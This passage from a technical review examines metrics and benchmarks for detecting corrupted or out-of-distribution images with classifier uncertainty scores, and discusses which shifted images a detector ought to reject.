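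DeVries and Taylor cite this earlier work for their metrics but define detection error as the minimum over all thresholds, which is one minus the detection accuracy of Lee and colleagues. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with small ImageNet photographs as the outliers, they report an FPR95 of 0.410 and a detection error of 0.143, whereas the ODIN paper's definition would give an error of 0.230. The detectors library has a separate function for each definition, and anyone comparing papers needs to check which one each paper used.

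### A threshold chosen on the test data

Detection accuracy uses the best threshold, which is chosen from the scores of both groups, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception* (2020) notes. Lee and colleagues call the metric "threshold-independent", which is true only in the sense that the researcher doesn't have to supply a threshold. In practice, nobody has the scores of blurred images that a camera has yet to produce.

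Small tests therefore overstate balanced accuracy. If the scores are random and each group has four images, the best threshold still has an average balanced accuracy of 0.67. With 100 images in each group the average is 0.54, and with 50,000 it is 0.502. The bias is negligible for a test on the full validation set.

A larger test doesn't solve the other problem, because the best threshold for strong blur may be a poor one for mild blur or fog. DeVries and Taylor tested a threshold chosen without any outliers. They set it to separate the familiar images that the network classified correctly from those it got wrong, then used it to detect outliers. The table shows the detection error for three networks trained on CIFAR-10.

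| Network | Score | Threshold tuned on outliers | Threshold from misclassified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | Largest probability | 0.116 | 0.118 |
| DenseNet | Learned confidence | 0.109 | 0.127 |
| Wide ResNet | Largest probability | 0.124 | 0.125 |
| Wide ResNet | Learned confidence | 0.097 | 0.106 |
| VGG13 | Largest probability | 0.117 | 0.123 |
| VGG13 | Learned confidence | 0.091 | 0.108 |

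The errors rose by less than two percentage points, so the practical threshold worked fairly well. On DenseNet, however, the learned confidence ranked better with the tuned threshold and worse with the practical one. A user without outliers to tune on would therefore have picked the wrong method by relying on detection accuracy.

The other metrics can also depend on information about the outliers. ODIN's AUROC, for example, depends on settings that Liang and colleagues chose using 1,000 images set aside from each outlier dataset. The equivalent in a corruption test would be tuning a detector on blurred images and then testing it on other images with the same blur.

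### Which group is positive

The meanings of "true positive rate" and "false positive rate" depend on which images a paper treats as positive. Liang and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, and DeVries and Taylor treat the familiar images as positive, so a true positive is a familiar image that the system accepts and a false positive is an outlier that it accepts. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) treats the outliers as positive, so a true positive is an outlier that the system rejects. Liang and colleagues' detector also outputs 1 for an outlier, even though outliers are the negative group in their metrics.

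The choice of positive class makes no difference to AUROC as long as the direction of the score changes with it. A confidence score should be higher for clean images and an uncertainty score higher for corrupted ones, and the number of correctly ordered pairs is the same either way. If a researcher switches the labels but forgets to reverse the score, the AUROC becomes one minus the correct value, which is 0.1875 in the example. A value well below 0.5 may be a sign of this mistake, although some detectors do rank blurred images as more familiar than clean ones.

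FPR95 does depend on which images count as positive. Take the detector that gives 90% of the blurred images higher scores than any clean image and the other 10% lower scores than any clean image. With the clean images as positive, the system accepts 95% of them and lets through 10% of the blurred ones, so FPR95 is 0.10. With the blurred images as positive, the system must reject 95% of them, which requires a threshold below every clean score. The system then rejects all the clean images too, so FPR95 is 1.

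AUPR also depends on which class is treated as positive, so it has two versions, AUPR-in and AUPR-out. A column headed just "AUPR" is therefore ambiguous. Kaur and colleagues have such a column in one table, and readers can tell that it holds AUPR-in only by comparing it with another table in the same paper. Authors also disagree about which version matters more. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception* treats AUPR-in as central, but AUPR-out more directly describes the task of a system meant to reject blurred images.

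### What pooling does to each metric

When a study combines several corruptions into one outlier set, the pooled score equals the mean of the separate scores for some metrics but not others. This holds for AUROC if the corruption sets are the same size and share one set of clean images. Each pair of a clean and a corrupted image in the pooled test belongs to exactly one of the separate tests, and each test contributes the same number of pairs. It also holds for FPR95 under these conditions, because its threshold depends only on the clean images.

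Pooled detection accuracy is at most the mean of the separate values, because separate tests use the best threshold for each corruption, while the pooled test uses one threshold for all of them. Suppose the clean scores are the same as before, four low-contrast copies score 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, and four brightened copies score 0.25, 0.35, 0.4 and 0.5.

| Outliers | AUROC | Detection accuracy | A best threshold |
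|---|---|---|---|
| Low contrast | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Brightened | 0.6875 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Mean of the two | 0.84375 | 0.875 | |
| Pooled | 0.84375 | 0.8125 | 0.35 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the system rejects all of the low-contrast images and no clean ones, but it also misses every brightened image. With a threshold of 0.35, it rejects most of the brightened images but also one clean image.

Published results follow the same pattern. DeVries and Taylor tested a DenseNet trained on house numbers against five sets of outlier photographs, first separately and then together. Four have 10,000 images and the fifth has 8,925, so the means in the table are weighted by size. All values use the largest predicted probability as the score.

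| Metric | Mean of the separate tests | Pooled test |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.973 | 0.973 |
| FPR95 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| Detection error (minimum) | 0.068 | 0.072 |
| AUPR-in | 0.988 | 0.951 |
| AUPR-out | 0.932 | 0.984 |

The two AUPRs moved in opposite directions because the pooled test has about five times as many outliers but no more familiar images. DeVries and Taylor argue that the pooled test best resembles real use, where a detector has to work with a single threshold. That is a good reason to pool when the metric involves a threshold, but for AUROC, pooling equal-sized sets gives the same result as averaging their separate scores.

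### Error bars when the images come in pairs

Each corrupted image is an altered copy of a clean one, so the scores of the two images tend to be correlated. The standard formulas for the uncertainty of an AUROC wrongly assume here that the clean and corrupted scores are independent.

The example shows how ignoring the pairs can make error bars too wide. Each photograph gets a sum, which is the share of clean images that score lower than its blurred copy plus the share of blurred images that score higher than its original. The four sums are 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, 0.75 + 1 = 1.75, 1 + 0.75 = 1.75 and 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. A photograph with a high score in both versions raises AUROC through its blurred copy and lowers it through its original, so much of the variation cancels out. The standard deviation of the four sums, divided by the square root of four, gives a standard error of 0.07. Treating the eight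 images as unrelated gives 0.17, though four photographs are far too few to trust either number.

When a test set contains many corrupted copies of each photograph, the error bars can instead be too narrow, because a formula that treats fifteen copies as fifteen independent images overestimates how much information they hold. If the scores of any two copies have a correlation of 0.5, the fifteen copies are equivalent to 15 / (1 + 14 × 0.5), or about 1.9, independent images for estimating an average.

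Resampling by source photograph solves both problems. The researcher draws 50,000 photographs at random from the 50,000 in the validation set, with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. Each draw includes the photograph's clean version and all its corrupted copies. The researcher recomputes the metric, repeats the procedure perhaps a thousand times, and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results. To compare two detectors, the researcher should compute the metric for both on each resample and record the difference, since both will usually do badly on many of the same photographs.

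The "±" in published tables often shows how much a result varies between training runs, with the test images held fixed. DeVries and Taylor averaged over five training runs, and Kong and colleagues give the standard deviation over five random initializations. Resampling the photographs shows how much the result depends on which images are in the test. A difference between two methods should be larger than both kinds of variation before anyone takes it seriously.

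### Why a ratio of average scores can mislead

Some papers also report the ratio of the average uncertainty for outliers to the average for inliers. This ratio is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how well a threshold can separate the two groups. In the example, the average is 0.5875 for the blurred images and 0.3 for the clean ones, a ratio of about 2. If the highest blurred score were 9 instead of 0.9, the ratio would be 8.7, but AUROC would still be 0.8125 because that image already scored higher than every clean one. Adding 1 to all eight original scores would cut the ratio to 1.2 and also leave AUROC unchanged.

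This happens with real data too. In *Not Just How Much, But Where*, Toure and Stephens (2026) divide epistemic uncertainty into a contribution from each class, defined as the variance of the class's predicted probability divided by twice the mean of that probability. These contributions sum to approximately the mutual information. They compared this sum with mutual information and with the plain sum of the variances, using a model that predicted whether intensive care patients would die. The outliers were newborns.

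| Epistemic score | Ratio of averages | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 1.61 | 0.802 |
| Sum of class contributions | 1.62 | 0.815 |
| Sum of variances | 1.71 | 0.778 |

The sum of variances had the largest ratio and the lowest AUROC of the three. Toure and Stephens explain that it gave most patients in both groups a score near zero and a few in each group a much higher one. The high scores raised the average for the newborns, but most newborns still had scores similar to those of the other patients. With a deep ensemble, the sum of variances again had the largest ratio, 2.72, and the lowest AUROC, although the three AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.750 to 0.753.

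## What uncertainty methods score on corrupted images

In Krishnan and Tickoo's test on blurred images, the AUROCs of the eight methods differed by only 0.04. In 2024, Mucsányi and colleagues compared eighteen methods on a mixture of corruptions and found much larger differences. The methods that detected corruption best were often not the ones that should do best in theory, and the ranking changed with corruption severity, task and dataset.

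### Eighteen methods on one network

All eighteen methods used a ResNet-50, so the choice of network can't explain the differences between them. Mucsányi and colleagues started from published weights and trained for another 50 passes through the ImageNet training set. They ran each method with five random seeds and reported the mean, lowest and highest results. They tested a nineteenth method only on CIFAR-10 because it needed too much memory and trained unstably on ImageNet. The baseline, an ordinary network, classified 78.5% of clean images correctly.

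Twelve of the eighteen methods produce several predictions for each image, or a distribution over predictions. They include deep and shallow ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, the Laplace approximation and evidential networks. The researchers used the best of up to fourteen score formulas for each of these methods. The other six, such as Mahalanobis and DDU, had one fixed score for detecting corruption. This gave the first group a slight advantage, because the best result from fourteen formulas will usually beat the result from a single formula, even when no formula is better than the others.

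The researchers also tuned training settings, such as the learning rate. They chose the settings whose uncertainty scores best predicted the network's mistakes on validation images, so the tuning did not directly select for the ability to detect corruption.

In the main test, with all corruptions at severity two, Mahalanobis came first and DDU last. DDU's AUROC was 0.675, so a random corrupted image got a higher score than a random clean one only about two times in three.

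The gap between Mahalanobis and DDU is surprisingly large, given that both measure how unusual an image's features are. Mucsányi and colleagues think Mahalanobis probably won because it was the only method trained on corrupted images. It also uses features from several layers, whereas DDU uses only the layer before the logits. Earlier layers may keep more information about blur and noise, since a classifier doesn't need that information to identify the object and may discard it in later layers. The comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

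Among the twelve methods that make several predictions, the shallow ensemble did best. It was also fast, taking 0.065 seconds per batch of ImageNet images, compared with 0.061 for the ordinary network, 0.48 for the deep ensemble, 1.5 for Mahalanobis and 2.1 for Monte Carlo dropout. These times depend partly on the machine, but the large differences are consistent.

### Results by severity

Every method's AUROC rose steadily with severity, but Mahalanobis, which did best on the main test, improved less than the others. Both ensembles overtook it at severity three and stayed ahead. At severities four and five, it scored lower than the ordinary network.

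Mucsányi and colleagues show these results as charts. Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021) give exact values at each severity in an older study on small images, *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration*. They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and tested it on motion-blurred copies of its images.

Their scores come from splitting the logits into two parts. The logit for class i is

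l_i = ‖f‖ × ‖w_i‖ × cos φ_i

where f is the image's feature vector, w_i is the vector of weights for that class, and φ_i is the angle between them. Subtracting the average logit from the largest one gives

U = ‖f‖ × h

where h is the largest value of ‖w_i‖ cos φ_i minus the average over all classes. The length ‖f‖ is the same for every class, while h depends on how clearly the features point towards one class. All three quantities should be lower for unfamiliar images. The combined score U also has a direct meaning, since the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform prediction to the network's prediction always lies between U − ln M and U for M classes. A small U therefore means that the prediction is close to uniform.

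Tian and colleagues expected blur to affect mainly the length and new classes to affect mainly the angles. They also proposed Geometric ODIN, which trains only on clean images and adds two small learned adjustments to the final layer. The adjustments help the network reach confident predictions during training, so the features can stay more sensitive to changes in the image. The table gives AUROCs for motion blur, averaged over five runs.

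| Network and score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, length | 0.587 | 0.646 | 0.692 | 0.692 | 0.727 |
| Ordinary, angles | 0.610 | 0.698 | 0.764 | 0.765 | 0.814 |
| Ordinary, combined | 0.607 | 0.684 | 0.743 | 0.743 | 0.787 |
| Geometric ODIN, combined | 0.669 | 0.779 | 0.858 | 0.858 | 0.911 |

With the ordinary network, the angles detected motion blur, zoom blur and shot noise better than the length, contrary to expectation. The length became better for motion blur only after the change to the final layer. A score designed for covariate shift can therefore perform worse than one designed for semantic shift, depending on the network.

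The gap between methods also depends on severity. Geometric ODIN beats the ordinary network on the combined score by 0.062 at severity one and by 0.124 at severity five. Severities three and four give almost the same results, probably because the two blurs are nearly the same on such small images.

A method with an AUROC of 0.669 can still miss most corrupted images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of clean images, Geometric ODIN rejected only 13% of the mildly blurred ones. At severity five it rejected 56%, compared with 34% for the ordinary network using the same score.

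### Tuning on the test corruptions

Mucsányi and colleagues tuned the layer weights of the Mahalanobis method on clean images and ImageNet-C images at severity two, the same kind of images as in the main test. The tuning could therefore favor the layers that respond most to these corruptions. A user who doesn't know how a camera's images will be corrupted has no such examples for tuning.

The method learned only one weight per layer in this step, and that was apparently enough to put it first. It lost its lead at severity three, although only the strength of the corruptions had changed. A stricter check would tune the weights on noise and weather, for example, and test them on blur.

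Choosing the best of fourteen formulas raises a weaker form of the same problem. Mucsányi and colleagues recommend choosing the formula by its performance, because no intuition about the formulas held consistently. But choosing by performance on corrupted images requires having some of those images, and the formula that works well for one corruption may not work well for another.

Researchers can also train the whole network on the corruptions. In *Bridging In- and Out-of-distribution Samples for Their Better Discriminability*, Techapanurak, Dang and Okatani (2021) did this with all 75 of ImageNet-C's combinations of corruption and severity. They reasoned that mild corruption leaves an image familiar, severe corruption makes it unfamiliar, and most corrupted images fall in between.

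The method has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on clean images.
2. Apply each of the 75 corruptions to the training images and measure the network's accuracy a on them.
3. Give images with that corruption a "soft" label, which assigns probability a to the true class and divides the rest equally among the other classes.
4. Train a new network from scratch, with about 80% clean images and 20% corrupted ones.

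The uncertainty score is the entropy of the new network's prediction. Suppose there are 100 classes, and the first network classifies 20% of images correctly after a certain blur. The soft label then gives the true class a probability of 0.2 and each other class about 0.008. Its entropy is 4.18 nats, close to the maximum of 4.61. The label of a clean image has an entropy of zero, so the new network learns directly from the labels to give clean images low scores and blurred images high ones.

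If someone then tested this network on ImageNet-C's corruptions, a high AUROC would mostly show that the training had worked. It would be only weak evidence that the network could detect corruptions it wasn't trained on. Techapanurak and colleagues avoided this problem by using other datasets as the outliers. The table shows the AUROC for a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with entropy as the score in both columns.

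| Outliers | Ordinary training | Training with corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of scenes (iSUN) | 0.740 | 0.994 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.789 | 0.992 |
| Photographs of food (Food-101) | 0.882 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.788 | 0.722 |

The exception, CIFAR-10, has different classes from CIFAR-100 but very similar-looking images, since both come from the same collection. Training on corruptions may have made the network more sensitive to image quality and processing than to unfamiliar objects. That would help it detect outliers from other sources but not those from CIFAR-10.

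Training with a single corruption can greatly increase the share of outliers a network rejects. An ordinary network rejected 25% of the outliers on average when it accepted 95% of CIFAR-100 images. Adding only elastic distortion to its training raised this to 78%, and adding all fifteen corruptions raised it to 86%. Adding any one of the four blurs raised it to between 33% and 38%. Researchers who train with even one of the fifteen should therefore name it, even when their outliers are not corrupted images.

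In an earlier experiment, Techapanurak and colleagues treated every corrupted image as fully unfamiliar. This improved detection but lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images from 79.2% to 76.6%. With soft labels, accuracy stayed at 79.2%.

### Disagreement is often not the best score

Mucsányi and colleagues found that the aleatoric part of the entropy decomposition was almost always better than the epistemic part at detecting corrupted ImageNet images, even though the test is supposed to measure epistemic uncertainty. For one method, which replaces the final layer with a Gaussian process, scores based on disagreement did notably worse than the average entropy of the predictions. For Monte Carlo dropout, disagreement did about as well as the other scores on mild corruptions but worse than them on more severe ones.

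The shallow ensemble is perhaps the clearest case. It was the best of the twelve methods that make several predictions when the researchers could choose its uncertainty formula freely. When they used mutual information instead, it did no better than the ordinary network.

This is partly because the two scores are strongly rank-correlated. The correlation was at least 0.78 on ImageNet and, for eleven of the twelve methods, at least 0.93 on CIFAR-10. Corruption should add mainly epistemic uncertainty, so Mucsányi and colleagues checked whether it would weaken the correlation. On ImageNet, the correlations fell only slightly.

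They also trained the methods on different amounts of CIFAR-10 data. In theory, more data should lower only the epistemic score. When the training set grew from 10% to 100% of the data, a deep ensemble's average epistemic score fell from 0.161 to 0.037, but its average aleatoric score also fell, from 0.235 to 0.084. So the aleatoric score evidently included much uncertainty that more data could remove, which may be why it can be used to detect unfamiliar images at all.

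The Mahalanobis score, by contrast, had almost no correlation with disagreement among human annotators, and its rank correlation with the ordinary network's score was only 0.15. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest using the Mahalanobis score for epistemic uncertainty and the ordinary network's score for aleatoric uncertainty. These two scores are clearly less redundant than the two components of the entropy. However, the Mahalanobis score's success at detecting unfamiliar images depended on tuning with the right corruptions.

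These findings all predate 2025. More recent evidence is consistent with them, though it doesn't come from corrupted ImageNet images. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, trained an ensemble of five networks on CIFAR-10 and tested it on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 images and 20% house numbers. The house numbers tended to have high total entropy, but so did many CIFAR-10 images. The house numbers' epistemic scores weren't systematically higher than those of the CIFAR-10 images.

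Aldomà and colleagues then removed the most uncertain images and measured accuracy on the rest. Removing images by their epistemic score worked worst, behind the aleatoric score and the largest predicted probability. They also cite two 2025 papers, by Schweighofer and colleagues and by Kotelevskii and colleagues, in which aleatoric scores detected unfamiliar inputs better than epistemic scores did.

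Their explanation is that an ensemble can express doubt only through its predicted classes. If all five networks confidently give a strange image the same wrong class, the entropy is low, and no way of dividing it into parts will reveal a problem. They propose adding a third quantity, the probability p(x) of the image itself under the training distribution. Multiplying it by the predicted probability of the class gives the joint probability

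p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y|x)

In the experiment by Aldomà and colleagues, this worked much better than the other scores, but only because they supplied the correct value of p(x), which nobody would have in practice. They acknowledge that estimating it for real images is very difficult. Results on corrupted images are another reason for caution, because GLOW, which estimates such probabilities, usually ranked clean and frosted images in the wrong order.

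### Finding mistakes as severity rises

Detecting a corrupted image is a different task from predicting whether the network will misclassify it. Mucsányi and colleagues tested the second task, called failure detection, by calculating the AUROC for separating misclassified images from correctly classified ones. On clean ImageNet images, most methods scored within 0.014 of the ordinary network. The two evidential networks scored considerably higher, but they were less accurate classifiers, and their advantage disappeared when the researchers required similar accuracy.

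The researchers then repeated the test on corrupted images at each severity. At severity five, accuracy fell below 25%, but the AUROC for failure detection remained almost constant for every method except Mahalanobis. The other methods' uncertainty scores could still be used to rank correct answers above wrong ones, even though far fewer answers were correct.

Another measure shows how much a user gains from rejecting uncertain images. It is the accuracy on the images that remain after the most uncertain ones are rejected, averaged over all rejection rates. On clean images, every method except Mahalanobis scored above 0.91. Scores fell on corrupted images because accuracy fell, but the gap between the score and the accuracy without rejection grew. This is partly because there was more room for improvement. A network that is right 78.5% of the time can gain at most 0.215 from rejecting images,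 while one that is right 25% of the time can gain up to 0.75.

Mahalanobis was the best method at detecting severity-two corruption but one of the worst at predicting mistakes. It predicted them poorly when the test images were all clean or all corrupted. It improved only when the test set contained both, because corrupted images are more often misclassified and it could recognize many of them. Across all the methods, AUROC for detecting corruption was the only main metric with no clear relationship to the others, so choosing a method by this metric could easily lead to one that predicts mistakes poorly.

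Failure detection was much less robust on CIFAR-10, where it worsened along with accuracy as the corruptions became more severe. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's more varied training photographs may explain the difference. If so, the ImageNet result may depend on a large and varied training set, which many specialized classifiers lack.

### From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

Researchers often test uncertainty methods on CIFAR-10 because training on small images takes much less compute. Mucsányi and colleagues ran the same tasks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and compared the rankings of the methods to see whether the CIFAR-10 results hold on ImageNet. The table lists five of the thirteen metrics.

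| Metric | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.610 |
| AUROC for failure detection | 0.515 |
| AUROC for detecting corruption | 0.368 |
| Classification accuracy | 0.220 |
| Agreement with human uncertainty | 0.084 |

The correlation was 0.5 or lower for nine of the thirteen metrics, and the best method also changed on nine of them. Mucsányi and colleagues advise researchers to test a method on the kind of data they plan to use it on before making basic design decisions.

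The difference may not come entirely from the images. On CIFAR-10, they trained a Wide ResNet from scratch for most methods, while on ImageNet they continued training an existing ResNet-50. The change of network or training schedule might also have reordered the methods. Whatever the cause, someone reading a paper that reports only CIFAR-10 results can't assume the methods would rank the same way on ImageNet.

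Results on small images can be misleading, as DDU shows. Tian and colleagues tested it on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and found an AUROC of 0.760, compared with 0.706 for an ordinary network's largest predicted probability. DDU came last on ImageNet, though a reader would reasonably have expected it to beat an ordinary network there too. The two studies differ in more than the dataset, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

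On both datasets, detection improved with corruption severity, aleatoric and epistemic scores were strongly correlated, and Mahalanobis came first at severity two after being tuned on that severity. These patterns seem safer to generalize than the ranking of individual methods.

Two 2026 papers, *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* and *The Signal in the Noise*, test on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and Aldomà and colleagues also used CIFAR-10 networks. These results help show how the scores behave, but they are weak evidence of how the methods would rank on ImageNet-C.

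The ImageNet rankings are also dated. Krishnan and Tickoo used a ResNet-50, as did Mucsányi and colleagues, and it loses far more accuracy on corrupted images than DINOv3 does. If DINOv3's predictions also stay confident on these images, scores based on those predictions may detect corruption less well than they do on a ResNet-50, and methods that use features may rank higher. Testing this would require repeating the comparison on a network like DINOv3.

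## Whether a corrupted image of a known class should be rejected

A network such as DINOv3 classifies most corrupted images correctly, so low uncertainty about them is mostly justified. A corruption test would penalize the network for that low uncertainty. Whether the penalty is appropriate depends on what a system should reject, and researchers disagree. Some want to reject whatever differs from the training data, some want to accept any image of a known class, and others want to reject only images the model misclassifies.

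### The same images under each rule

These rules differ widely in the main test by Mucsányi and colleagues. Their ordinary network classified 78.5% of clean images correctly, and corruption at severity two lowered its accuracy by 27%. Its accuracy on corrupted images was therefore 57.3% if that fall is relative, or 51.5% if it is in percentage points. Either way, the network classified more than half of the "outliers" correctly.

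The table applies each rule perfectly to 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted images, using the relative fall.

| Rule | Clean images rejected | Corrupted images rejected | Correct answers given | Wrong answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject whatever differs | 0 | 1,000 | 785 | 215 |
| Accept every known class | 0 | 0 | 1,358 | 642 |
| Reject only mistakes | 215 | 427 | 1,358 | 0 |

Rejecting every corrupted image, and only those, discards 573 correct answers and accepts 215 wrong ones. A system that does this would therefore treat 788 of the 2,000 images differently from one that rejects all the wrong answers and nothing else.

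AUROC makes the conflict just as plain. Suppose a detector gives every misclassified image a score of 1 and every correctly classified image a score of 0, so it catches all mistakes and raises no false alarms. Let e_in be the error rate on clean images and e_out the error rate on corrupted ones. In a random pair, the corrupted image has the higher score if the network misclassifies it and gets the clean one right. If the network gets both right or both wrong, the pair is a tie and counts as half. This gives

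AUROC = e_out(1 − e_in) + ½ [e_out e_in + (1 − e_out)(1 − e_in)] = (1 + e_out − e_in) / 2

Here e_in is 0.215 and e_out is 0.427 or 0.485, depending on how one reads the 27%. A perfect detector of mistakes would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.61 or 0.64. This would place it below all eighteen methods in the benchmark, the worst of which, DDU, scored 0.675.

Breaking the ties in favor of corrupted images would raise the AUROC. But as long as every misclassified image scores higher than every correctly classified one, the AUROC can't exceed 1 − e_in(1 − e_out), which is 0.88 or 0.89. Conversely, a detector that separates clean and corrupted images perfectly, but gives the same score to all the images in each group, would get an AUROC of only 0.62 or 0.65 for finding the misclassified ones.

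Mucsányi and colleagues cite the fall in accuracy as evidence that images corrupted at severity two are far enough from the training data to serve as an outlier set. But the same accuracy figure shows that most of these images were still classified correctly, so rejecting them wasn't necessary to avoid wrong answers.

### Rejecting whatever differs from the training data

This rule makes the most sense for a system that should react to abnormal conditions even when its current output is right. *OCCUQ* (Heidrich, Beemelmanns and colleagues, 2025) studies such a system for self-driving cars. The system takes pictures from six cameras and predicts which parts of the surrounding space are occupied, and by what. Its output is a grid of 200 × 200 × 16 cells, each half a meter wide, which the car's software uses to plan a path and avoid collisions.

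The system was tested with five kinds of corruption, including fog, snow, motion blur and missing cameras, at three severities. Accuracy was measured by intersection over union, which is the number of cells occupied in both the prediction and the true map, divided by the number occupied in at least one of them. Accuracy fell from 0.329 on clean scenes to 0.242 on corrupted ones.

Replacing "corrupted" with "wrong" would be hard here, since a map of 640,000 cells is almost never entirely right or entirely wrong. A broken camera will also probably still be broken in the next frame, so the car may need to slow down or switch to a fallback even if the latest map was good enough.

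Heidrich and colleagues adapted DDU to this task by computing the density of each cell's features and averaging over the scene. It separated clean from corrupted scenes with an AUROC of 0.802, compared with 0.696 for an ensemble of five networks and 0.541 for the entropy of an ordinary network's predictions. DDU's last place on ImageNet-C therefore doesn't mean it is a poor detector of corruption everywhere. But when the researchers corrupted only the front camera and tried to identify the affected region, the AUROC was just 0.578.

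Rejection also makes sense when nobody could use the photograph. The VizWiz dataset contains pictures taken by blind people, who can't easily check whether a photograph is in focus. If a picture is too blurred to show what the person is asking about, requesting another one is more helpful than guessing.

In *Using Semantic Information for Defining and Detecting OOD Inputs*, Kaur, Ji and colleagues (2023) take a middle position, in which only some unusual images should be rejected. They distinguish the training distribution from the *intended distribution*, meaning all the images that the classifier ought to handle. If the training photographs of sitting birds all show birds in trees, a bird sitting on snow still belongs to the intended distribution. An image falls outside it if it shows a tree without a bird, or if it is so blurry or dark that it is difficult to label.

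One of their detectors uses a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to a class or to the background. The detector discards the background pixels and averages the network's confidence over the rest. In principle, it can accept an image of a blurred bird as long as the segmentation network still finds the bird.

For a corruption test, this position would mean rejecting only the images in which people can no longer name the object. ImageNet-C's severity levels don't identify those images. A brightened photograph may still be easy to recognize at severity 5, while a small object may disappear under a much weaker blur. Annotators would have to look at the corrupted copies, and although 3.75 million files are too many to label, a sample would be enough.

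### Accepting every image of a known class

In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) object to treating covariate shift as a reason for rejection. They argue that machine learning is supposed to generalize beyond the training data, and that a detector that flags every change in contrast, lighting or viewpoint works against that goal. In *full-spectrum detection*, the inliers include ordinary test images and covariate-shifted images of the same classes, and only images of new classes count as outliers.

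One of their three benchmarks shows why someone might want a detector to accept shifted inliers. The classifier identifies COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one Spanish collection, and the shifted inliers are chest X-rays from other sources, including a medical school in Hannover. The outliers include X-rays of bones and CT scans. A detector that rejected every X-ray from another hospital would be useless to that hospital, even if the images did look different from the Spanish ones.

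Yang and colleagues also designed a score, SEM, that should react to new classes and ignore changes in style. It uses two probability models. One estimates the probability p(x) of the features near the end of the network, which reflect both the object and the style of the image. The other estimates the probability p(x_n) of simple statistics from the first layer, which mainly reflect style. The score is

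SEM = log p(x) − log p(x_n)

and is higher for familiar images. If blur lowers both logarithms by 6, the score doesn't change. A new object in a familiar style lowers only log p(x), so the score falls. A perfect version of SEM would get an AUROC of about 0.5 on a corruption test, which here would be a success.

The subtraction relies on the object and the style being independent. Independence is plausible for a mild color change but less so for strong blur, which removes the details that identify the object.

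Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, extended full-spectrum detection to ImageNet. OpenOOD is a collection of standard tests and methods for OOD detection. For the shifted inliers they used three datasets:

- 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, drawn evenly from its 75 combinations of corruption and severity
- ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 images of known classes in other styles
- ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set of 10,000 photographs

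These were added to 45,000 clean validation images, and only images of new classes counted as outliers. The table gives AUROCs for a ResNet-50 on the harder group of new classes, SSB-hard and NINCO. MOS sorts the classes into groups and uses both the groups and the classes to detect outliers. SHE compares an image's features with those of training images.

| Score | Clean inliers only | Clean and shifted inliers |
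|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 0.760 | 0.608 |
| SHE | 0.738 | 0.612 |
| MOS | 0.729 | 0.662 |

AUROC fell by more than 0.10 for most methods, and it fell least for MOS. The detectors did worse on the shifted images than the pooled figures suggest. AUROC is an average over pairs of inliers and outliers, so the AUROC for all 95,000 inliers is the average of the AUROCs for the clean and shifted groups, weighted by size. Working backward from the pooled figures gives an AUROC on the shifted group of about 0.47 for the largest probability and 0.60 for MOS. Judged by its largest probability, the network was, if anything, slightly less certain about a shifted image of a known class than about an image of a new class.

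ImageNet-C makes up only a fifth of the shifted images, so these results don't show how much of the drop is due to corruption. But they show that a detector can perform reasonably well with clean inliers and fail once the inliers vary as much as real inputs might.

Training with AugMix, which mixes several distorted versions of each training image, raised SHE's full-spectrum AUROC from 0.612 to 0.697, the best result for this group of outliers. Methods that make classifiers more robust may therefore also make detectors less sensitive to harmless changes.

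Zhang and colleagues give practical reasons for counting corrupted images as inliers. A person sorting pictures of dogs and cars wouldn't call a blurry dog something new, and a system that rejects such images gains nothing from a classifier that can handle them. Their formal definition of OOD data is less clear on this point. Under that definition, a distribution is OOD if nearly all of its probability lies in a region where the training distribution has practically none. Taken literally, that could include the strongest corruptions, because hardly any ImageNet photographs look like severity-5 noise. These images still count as inliers because they keep the label of a known class.

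A serious objection to this rule is that the network misclassifies many of the shifted images. Its accuracy was 76.2% on clean inliers and 54.4% on all inliers together, which implies only about 35% on the shifted ones. A perfect full-spectrum detector would accept all the shifted images, and nearly two thirds of the network's predictions on them would be wrong. The goal of full-spectrum detection also includes making the classifier robust, so an ideal system wouldn't have this problem, but that is less helpful to someone who has to use an existing ResNet-50.

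OpenOOD adds shifted images only to the inliers, so a detector that reacts to style or corruption makes mistakes on the inliers and gains nothing on the outliers. In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) split ImageNet's classes into 500 known and 500 unknown ones, putting closely related classes in opposite halves where possible. Dalmatians are known, for example, but Great Pyrenees are not. Their ImageNet-FS-X test then adds shifted images from ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2 to both halves, according to class.

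They tested nine methods based on CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with written class names. All nine scored 0.037 to 0.073 lower when the shifted images were included. The best method, NegPrompt, fell from 0.810 to 0.751. The ranking of the methods changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Putting corruption on both sides therefore didn't remove the difficulty, although the drops were smaller than in the OpenOOD table. The two studies used different models and outliers, so the placement of the shifted images may not fully explain the smaller drops.

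### Rejecting only what the model gets wrong

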